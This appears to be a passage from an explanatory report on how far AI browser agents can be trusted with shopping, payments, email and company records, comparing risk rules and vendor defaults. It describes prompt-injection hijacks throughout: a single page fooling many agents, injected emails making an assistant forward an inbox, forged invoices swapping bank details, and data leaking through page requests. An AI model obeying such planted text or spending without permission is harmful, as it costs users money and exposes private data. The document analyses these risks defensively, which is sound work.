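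Fraud losses are mostly spread out, because fraudsters often have to fool people individually and what works on one person may fail on the next. Agents that run on the same model, however, can fail together. Suppose 100,000 agents each have a $100 card and a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of falling for an attack. If these events are independent, about 100 users lose their money in a typical month, and an insurer with $13,000 could cover almost any month. If instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per month that a single page fools all 100,000 agents, the average monthly loss is still $10,000, but the insurer needs $10 million to cover the month when it happens.

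Card fraud can also hit many people at once, since thieves who break into one shop's computers may get thousands of card numbers. But a bank can cancel those cards and refund the payments. It can't undo the leak of a medical history or refund a payment from a user's own cryptocurrency wallet. The comparison with cards is therefore strongest for small payments that someone can refund, and it hardly applies to private data.

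OpenAI's security chief hopes that users will one day trust the company's agent like their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague". Willison answers that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and nobody can hold an AI system accountable that way. His argument applies better to dishonest assistants than to hijacked ones. Fear of consequences stops a friend from stealing and gives her a reason to phone and check before she sends $400 to a stranger, but a skilled fraudster can still fool her. If developers had to pay for hijacks, they would have a similar reason to build in such a check, but the law on that is unsettled.

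### Where the rules agree and conflict

The table applies the rules to four tasks that an agent does unattended, each with a benefit of $5. It uses Willison's version of the abstention rule because Gartner's would block an AI browser from doing any of the tasks at work.

| Task | Avoid the trifecta | Rule of Two | Bounded loss | Expected loss | Measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices while logged out, without private data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with most models |
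| Order ink with a $30 prepaid card and a delivery address | No, if the address counts as private | No, without approval | Yes, if she can bear losing $30 and the address leaking | Yes, if the chance is below 1 in 6 and a leak would cost her little | With a model that tests well |
| Shop with access to $6,000 in a bank account | No | No, without approval | Only if she can bear losing $6,000 | Yes, if the chance is below 1 in 1,200 and the account details are worth little | Only with the best results |
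| Read a mailbox and answer strangers | No | No, without approval | No, if it holds anything she couldn't bear to see leaked | Unclear without a figure for a leak | Only with the best results |

All five rules allow the logged-out price comparison, but they differ on the $30 card because they use different criteria. The first two depend on the agent's abilities, regardless of the amount. That makes them too strict here for most people, since the worst outcome is a small loss and the leak of an address that many shops already have. The strictness would be justified for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

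The rules give different results for the $6,000 account for another reason. Expected loss and measured trust can both allow it, but they depend on the probability of a successful attack, which attackers can change. Bounded loss and the Rule of Two don't depend on that probability. When the rules conflict over money, it makes sense to apply the cap on losses first, then use expected loss to decide whether a task within the cap is worth doing. A poor test result can then rule out a particular model.

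A spending limit caps financial losses, but no similar cap exists for a mailbox. If a user trusts a model on its excellent test scores alone and lets it answer strangers' emails, one successful attack could expose years of other people's messages as well as her own. Rules that restrict what the agent can do are blunt, but they limit that exposure.

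## Which tasks are acceptable now, and under what conditions?

An AI agent acting on the web can reasonably do research while logged out, buy from a named shop using a card with a spending cap, and pay known bills within a limit. It shouldn't send money to new payees, control a wallet holding more than a small amount, or answer email across an entire mailbox unattended. Whether other tasks are acceptable depends mostly on what the agent can access while doing them.

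The table is for an individual who uses one of the best current models and could lose about $100 without hardship. The verdicts on money depend first on the cap on losses and then on the expected loss. Losses of private data have no such cap, so those verdicts depend on the open exits, the routes by which a hijacked agent could send money or data out.

| Task | Worst-case loss | Reversibility | Open exits | Conditions | Verdict |
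|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out research | What she typed and what the agent remembers about her | Leaks are permanent | Searches, page requests, forms | Memory off, nothing private in the request | Yes |
| Price comparison | The same, plus a bad choice based on a false claim | She can check before buying | Searches, page requests, forms | Logged out; she opens the best offer herself | Yes |
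| Purchase from a named shop with a capped card | The card's balance, her address and past orders | Money often, data never | Checkout, messages to sellers, page requests | No automatic top-up, no other payment method in the account, separate browser profile | Yes |
| Recurring bill to a known payee | The limit for each period until she notices | Usually good, as the company can credit her | Payments to that payee | The agent can't edit the payee or the limit, or log in to the bank | Yes |
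| Open-ended shopping | The card's balance and her address | Depends on the seller | Any shop's forms and checkout | Logged-out research, then a capped card and her approval of the order | Research yes, unattended buying no |
| Bank transfer to a new payee | The balance, or the daily limit for each day until she notices | Poor, especially for instant transfers | Any bank account | She checks and adds the payee herself | No |
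| Cryptocurrency wallet | Everything in the wallet | None, unless the recipient returns it | Any wallet address | A separate wallet with a small sum and no way to refill it | Main wallet no, small wallet yes |
| Reading email without sending | The mailbox, including password-reset links | None | Links, images, searches, page requests | No web access; summaries in plain text | Yes, if no exit stays open |
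| Answering email | The mailbox, the accounts it unlocks, and messages in her name | None | Replies and attachments, plus all the exits for reading | The agent drafts from one thread; she sends | Drafts yes, unattended sending no |
| Tax or medical forms | Identity numbers, income or health details, a false declaration | Errors usually, leaks never | The form and any other page the agent can open | The agent explains the blank form; she fills it in | Explaining yes, filling in no |
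| Company records | Everything the agent's account can read or change | Changes if there are backups, leaks never | Every connected app | The employer's approval, a narrow account, logs, no outside communication | Not on an employee's own decision |

Some users could reasonably relax the verdict on forms. Someone who can't fill in a tax return without help gains far more from an agent than a few minutes, and an agent that can open only the tax authority's site has few ways to leak her income. She may not need an agent for a fixed monthly bill, because a standing order at her bank can pay it without reading text written by strangers. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling agent actions for important or sensitive tasks, since the user may be unable to stop one that runs while she is offline.

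### Open-ended shopping

Suppose a user wants a printer for up to $100 and has no model in mind. She can leave the purchase to the agent under the cap on losses and, on plausible figures, under the expected-loss rule. If one such search in ten led to a scam shop, and the agent completed 28% of those purchases, as it did with payment scams in Wu and colleagues' test, she would lose $2.80 on average. That is less than the $5 worth of time she saves.

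The Rule of Two still requires her approval, and the stricter rule is better here because approval takes so little time. If she spends 30 seconds checking the final order and values her time at $30 an hour, the check costs her 25 cents. That cost is justified if the check stops one scam in ten.

The same check on a $3 item would save her at most 8 cents, so for a weekly grocery order of many small items, it makes more sense to pick one shop, set a cumulative budget and let the agent choose.

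For the printer, she can split the task. A logged-out agent does the research and returns a shortlist with model numbers, sellers and prices. She picks one, and an agent in a new session receives only that model number, the seller and a maximum price. A hidden instruction on a review site then never reaches the session that can pay, though the seller's page could still contain one. The shortlist may also repeat a false claim, so if the agent reports that a cheaper model has been discontinued, she should check the manufacturer's site before paying more.

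### Answering email

Meta illustrates its rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. To prevent an injected email from making it forward the inbox, the bot could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or have a person check any draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

None of these gives the user an assistant that answers strangers on its own. The test environment is useful to developers but not to her. A list of trusted senders also fails if an attacker breaks into a friend's account, much as he used the plumber's mailbox in the invoice example. Limiting the recipients is safer, because the attacker then has to be on the list or get someone on it to pass the data along.

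The rules differ most here, because even excellent test results don't limit the harm a leaked mailbox could do. Drafting avoids most of this dispute, since the agent writes the message and the user only has to read and send it.

That becomes tiring at fifty drafts a day. The agent could handle some of them automatically by choosing from fixed replies, such as "Thanks, I'll answer by Friday". With eight possible replies, each choice can reveal at most three bits, so a hijacked agent would need 18 replies to spell out a 16-digit card number. A software limit on automatic replies can stop it well before that.

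She could also give the agent a separate email address. If she is selling a bicycle, the agent could answer buyers from a mailbox that contains nothing else and that she never uses for password resets. It might still agree to sell the bicycle for $1, but it couldn't leak the correspondence in her main account.

### New payees

Most of the rules would forbid an unattended $2,000 transfer to a builder whose account number came from an email. They differ on a small transfer, such as $15 to a friend for dinner. The cap and the expected-loss rule would both allow it as long as the agent pays from an account with a low daily limit, but the Rule of Two would require approval.

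The size of a payment matters less than whether the agent can save a new payee. Banks may skip authentication for approved payees, so an attacker who gets his account onto a user's payee list through a $15 payment could take more later. Users should add payees themselves, even if they let the agent make small payments.

As with the plumber's invoice, she has to check the number against something other than the email, such as the builder's signed contract.

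### Splitting up the inbox

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." A request to "handle my inbox and pay what is due" is worse because one agent would need access to the mailbox, the web and the bank account. If the user has $8,000 and a daily transfer limit of $2,000, one malicious email could cost her $2,000 on the first day and expose her mailbox.

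She can get most of the same work done with separate steps, none of which has all those permissions.

| Step | Who does it | What they can read | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new mail | A model with no tools or web access | New messages | Show her plain text |
| Find bills | The same model, in a new session for each message | One message | Fill in the company, amount, due date and invoice number |
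| Pay bills | Ordinary software | Those four fields and her list of payees | Pay each listed company once a month, up to its limit |
| Add or change a payee | The user | Her contract or an old bill | Edit the list |
| Draft replies | A model, in a new session for each thread | One thread | Save a draft |
| Send replies | The user | The draft, recipient and attachments | Send |

The payment software takes account numbers only from the list, so a forged bill can't redirect the money. Suppose her usual bills are $90 for electricity, $40 for water and $30 for her phone, and she sets the limits at $120, $60 and $40. Forged emails could then raise her monthly total from $160 to $220. The extra $60 would go to her own suppliers, who could credit it to her next bills.

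The split makes summaries, known bills and drafts acceptable. She still handles new payees and sends each reply herself. An injection can still produce a false summary that hides an urgent message, so she should look through the inbox from time to time. A forged bill for $1 could also use up the month's payment to the electricity company, so the software should show her any second bill from the same company instead of ignoring it.

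Few people will build this themselves, but existing products can come close. Direct debits or standing orders can replace the payment software. For the summaries, people can use ChatGPT with an optional setting that, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, restricts browsing to cached pages, turns off agent mode and limits images. On a personal account, the setting can also block live access to connected services, so users may have to upload the messages they want summarised.

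Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, likes this setting because it blocks ways for data to leave, using deterministic mechanisms that don't rely on an AI system's judgement. He also takes its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect data against a determined attacker. OpenAI says the setting can't guarantee that no data gets out, for example through an app the user has left enabled.

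### What the providers allow by default

OpenAI shut down Atlas in August 2026 and moved its browsing abilities into ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, according to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the replacement, a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. The Google entries come from the company's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

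Anthropic's help pages don't quite agree on whether Claude may make purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August 2026, bans purchases and financial transactions in every mode. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as it stood in late November, bans investment transactions but doesn't list other purchases as banned, and it holds the user responsible for any purchases Claude makes.

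For Perplexity's Comet, AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) reports on an update from November 2025.

| Agent | Accounts it can use | Before it acts on a site | Before it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Those the user has signed in to there | Asks before each new site | Asks for confirmation in the chat |
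| Claude in Chrome | Those open in the same browser profile | Screens its own actions in the newer side panel; asks before financial sites; blocks adult and pirated content | Banned in August; unclear since |
| Gemini in Chrome | Every site the user is signed in to | Shows a plan; aims to ask before sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | May ask her to finish the payment herself |
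| Comet | Those open in the user's browser | Asks before interacting with pages, then remembers her answer for the task | Unclear |

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about the rule on financial sites. Its troubleshooting advice still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. A user who relies on that block should test it before staying logged in to her bank.

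It is also unclear when Comet asks for permission. AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, reports that its reviewers never saw Comet ask for approval, though they may have tested it before the update. If AlternativeTo is right, the agent asks first but may then repeat the approved kind of interaction without asking again. This is convenient for comparing flights but risky on a site with a payment form.

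Atlas had a logged-out mode, as OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* explains. The cloud browser has its own cookies, so it also starts without access to the sign-ins on the user's computer. But it keeps each new sign-in for later tasks until the session expires. If the user signs in to a marketplace on Monday and asks for a price comparison on Tuesday, the agent may do its research with access to her account. She can prevent this by clearing that site's data after each purchase.

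When Gemini works in the user's own Chrome, it can access every site she can, so Google offers less separation there. Google's assistant Gemini Spark can also use a remote browser, which stops and waits for her when a site requires a login. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

Anthropic's August ban is stricter on small purchases than the task table, which allows a purchase with a capped card. OpenAI's and Google's defaults are closer to the table. But confirmations can fail, and Google says Gemini might mistakenly buy something without the user's permission. None of the three companies describes a cap on total spending in these documents, so the user has to set one through her card.

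The defaults are less strict about private data than the table, because a confirmation before payment doesn't stop an agent from leaking emails through the websites it opens. Anthropic's automatic screening looks for data theft as well as injections. The company reports an attack success rate below 0.08% with its safeguards, in internal tests based on known effective techniques. That rate is very low, but it depends on one model screening another's actions rather than on blocking the routes by which data could leave.

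Anthropic's advice is much more cautious than its settings. The newer side panel approves actions automatically by default, but Anthropic suggests that users consider switching to manual approval when money, important files or messages sent in their name are at stake. It also strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for financial accounts or medical information. A user who followed all of this advice would make choices close to the verdicts in the task table.

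### What shops and banks allow

Even a safe purchase may break a shop's rules. Amazon bars other companies' shopping agents, and on 20 September 2026 it began blocking Meta's new agent, Muse (The Business Times, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site*, 2026). Shoppers who used Muse saw pop-ups saying that its use violated Amazon's terms. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that eBay and Kohl's also restrict agents to varying degrees, while Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify welcome them.

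Amazon cites security and privacy, but it also has commercial reasons. It has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and The Daily Upside expects it to earn nearly $84 billion from advertising this year, much of it from sellers who pay for a higher place in search results. An agent that ignores those paid placements is bad for that business even if the agent is safe.

Walmart's approach is more useful to a cautious buyer. It links an outside agent to the customer's account, where the customer can confirm purchases and set spending limits, according to Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The approach meets the table's main condition for a purchase from a named shop if Walmart's software enforces the limit and the agent can't change it.

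The legal position in the US is unsettled. In August 2026, an appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws it had relied on. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

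The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to shop. It leaves open claims over a website's terms of service, and it depends on how Comet works. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives instructions back, so Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly. The law firm Cooley warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. OpenAI's cloud browser may be one of these. If so, the separation that protects the user's own browser would weaken OpenAI's position in court.

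On 1 December, a federal judge narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

For the user, the more likely practical problem is a failed task. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that some sites' security measures prevented the reviewer from logging in during an August test. Anthropic also makes users responsible for respecting a website's restrictions on automated access. A buyer should therefore choose a shop that accepts her agent before she loads money onto a card for the agent to use.

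Banks' rules on agents are less clear than shops'. Painter told Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible for losses caused by an agent they authorised, but this doesn't establish that customers may let an agent log in. A customer has to check her own bank's terms, especially any rule against sharing access. OpenAI's sign-in form hides her password from the model, but the agent still receives a logged-in session, and a bank may object to that as much as to a shared password. Until her bank expressly allows agents to log in, she has good reason to keep the agent out of online banking and give it a capped card instead.

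### Company records and other people's data

OpenAI and Anthropic give conflicting advice about company records. OpenAI suggests using its cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update accounting software. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome on work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites containing other people's personal information.

Invoices are a difficult case because outsiders write them. A hijacked agent with access to the accounts could leak salaries or replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The agent wouldn't need permission to pay anyone, since an employee would later send the money to the false account. The company might not notice until the real supplier asked why it hadn't been paid.

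The company can redesign this task much like the inbox task. A model without tools copies the invoice number, supplier and amount into fixed fields, and ordinary software compares them with the purchase order. An employee handles any mismatch, and only someone who has checked with the supplier can change the supplier's bank details. The agent has no access to the payroll, so it can't leak that data.

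For the remaining permissions, OpenAI's advice to administrators on Lockdown Mode is helpful. It recommends against any action in an untrusted app, and against letting an agent write in a trusted app where an attacker might see the result. Under this advice, an agent could usually write a note in a private ledger but not post in a channel that outside contractors can read. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out, but it gives the agent data that an attacker may want.

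An individual can decide that convenience is worth the risk of a leaked order history, but an employee can't make that decision for the company's customers. Many employees may also use the same agent on the same records, so one successful attack could affect far more people than an attack on a single shopper. The company may have legal duties to those people too. Anthropic turns Claude in Chrome off by default for organisations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An administrator can turn it on, but Anthropic's agreement on patient data doesn't cover it.

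Companies can often take more risk with money than individuals, because they can treat occasional thefts as a running cost. But a firm whose agents make 10,000 purchases of up to $30 each still needs a limit on their total spending, since one malicious page could put up to $300,000 at risk.

An organisation can also control things that a single user can't. Anthropic lets administrators restrict Claude to approved sites and recommends a short list for organisations with sensitive data. Such a list matters because an AI browser can act across a company's systems and internal portals at the same time, as the United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* points out.

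The size of the organisation matters less than whose data the agent can reach. A dentist who works alone, perhaps on an ordinary consumer plan, can give an agent a card limited to $30 to buy office supplies. But she shouldn't let it read her patients' emails while it can also open web pages, even if she would accept that risk with her own emails.
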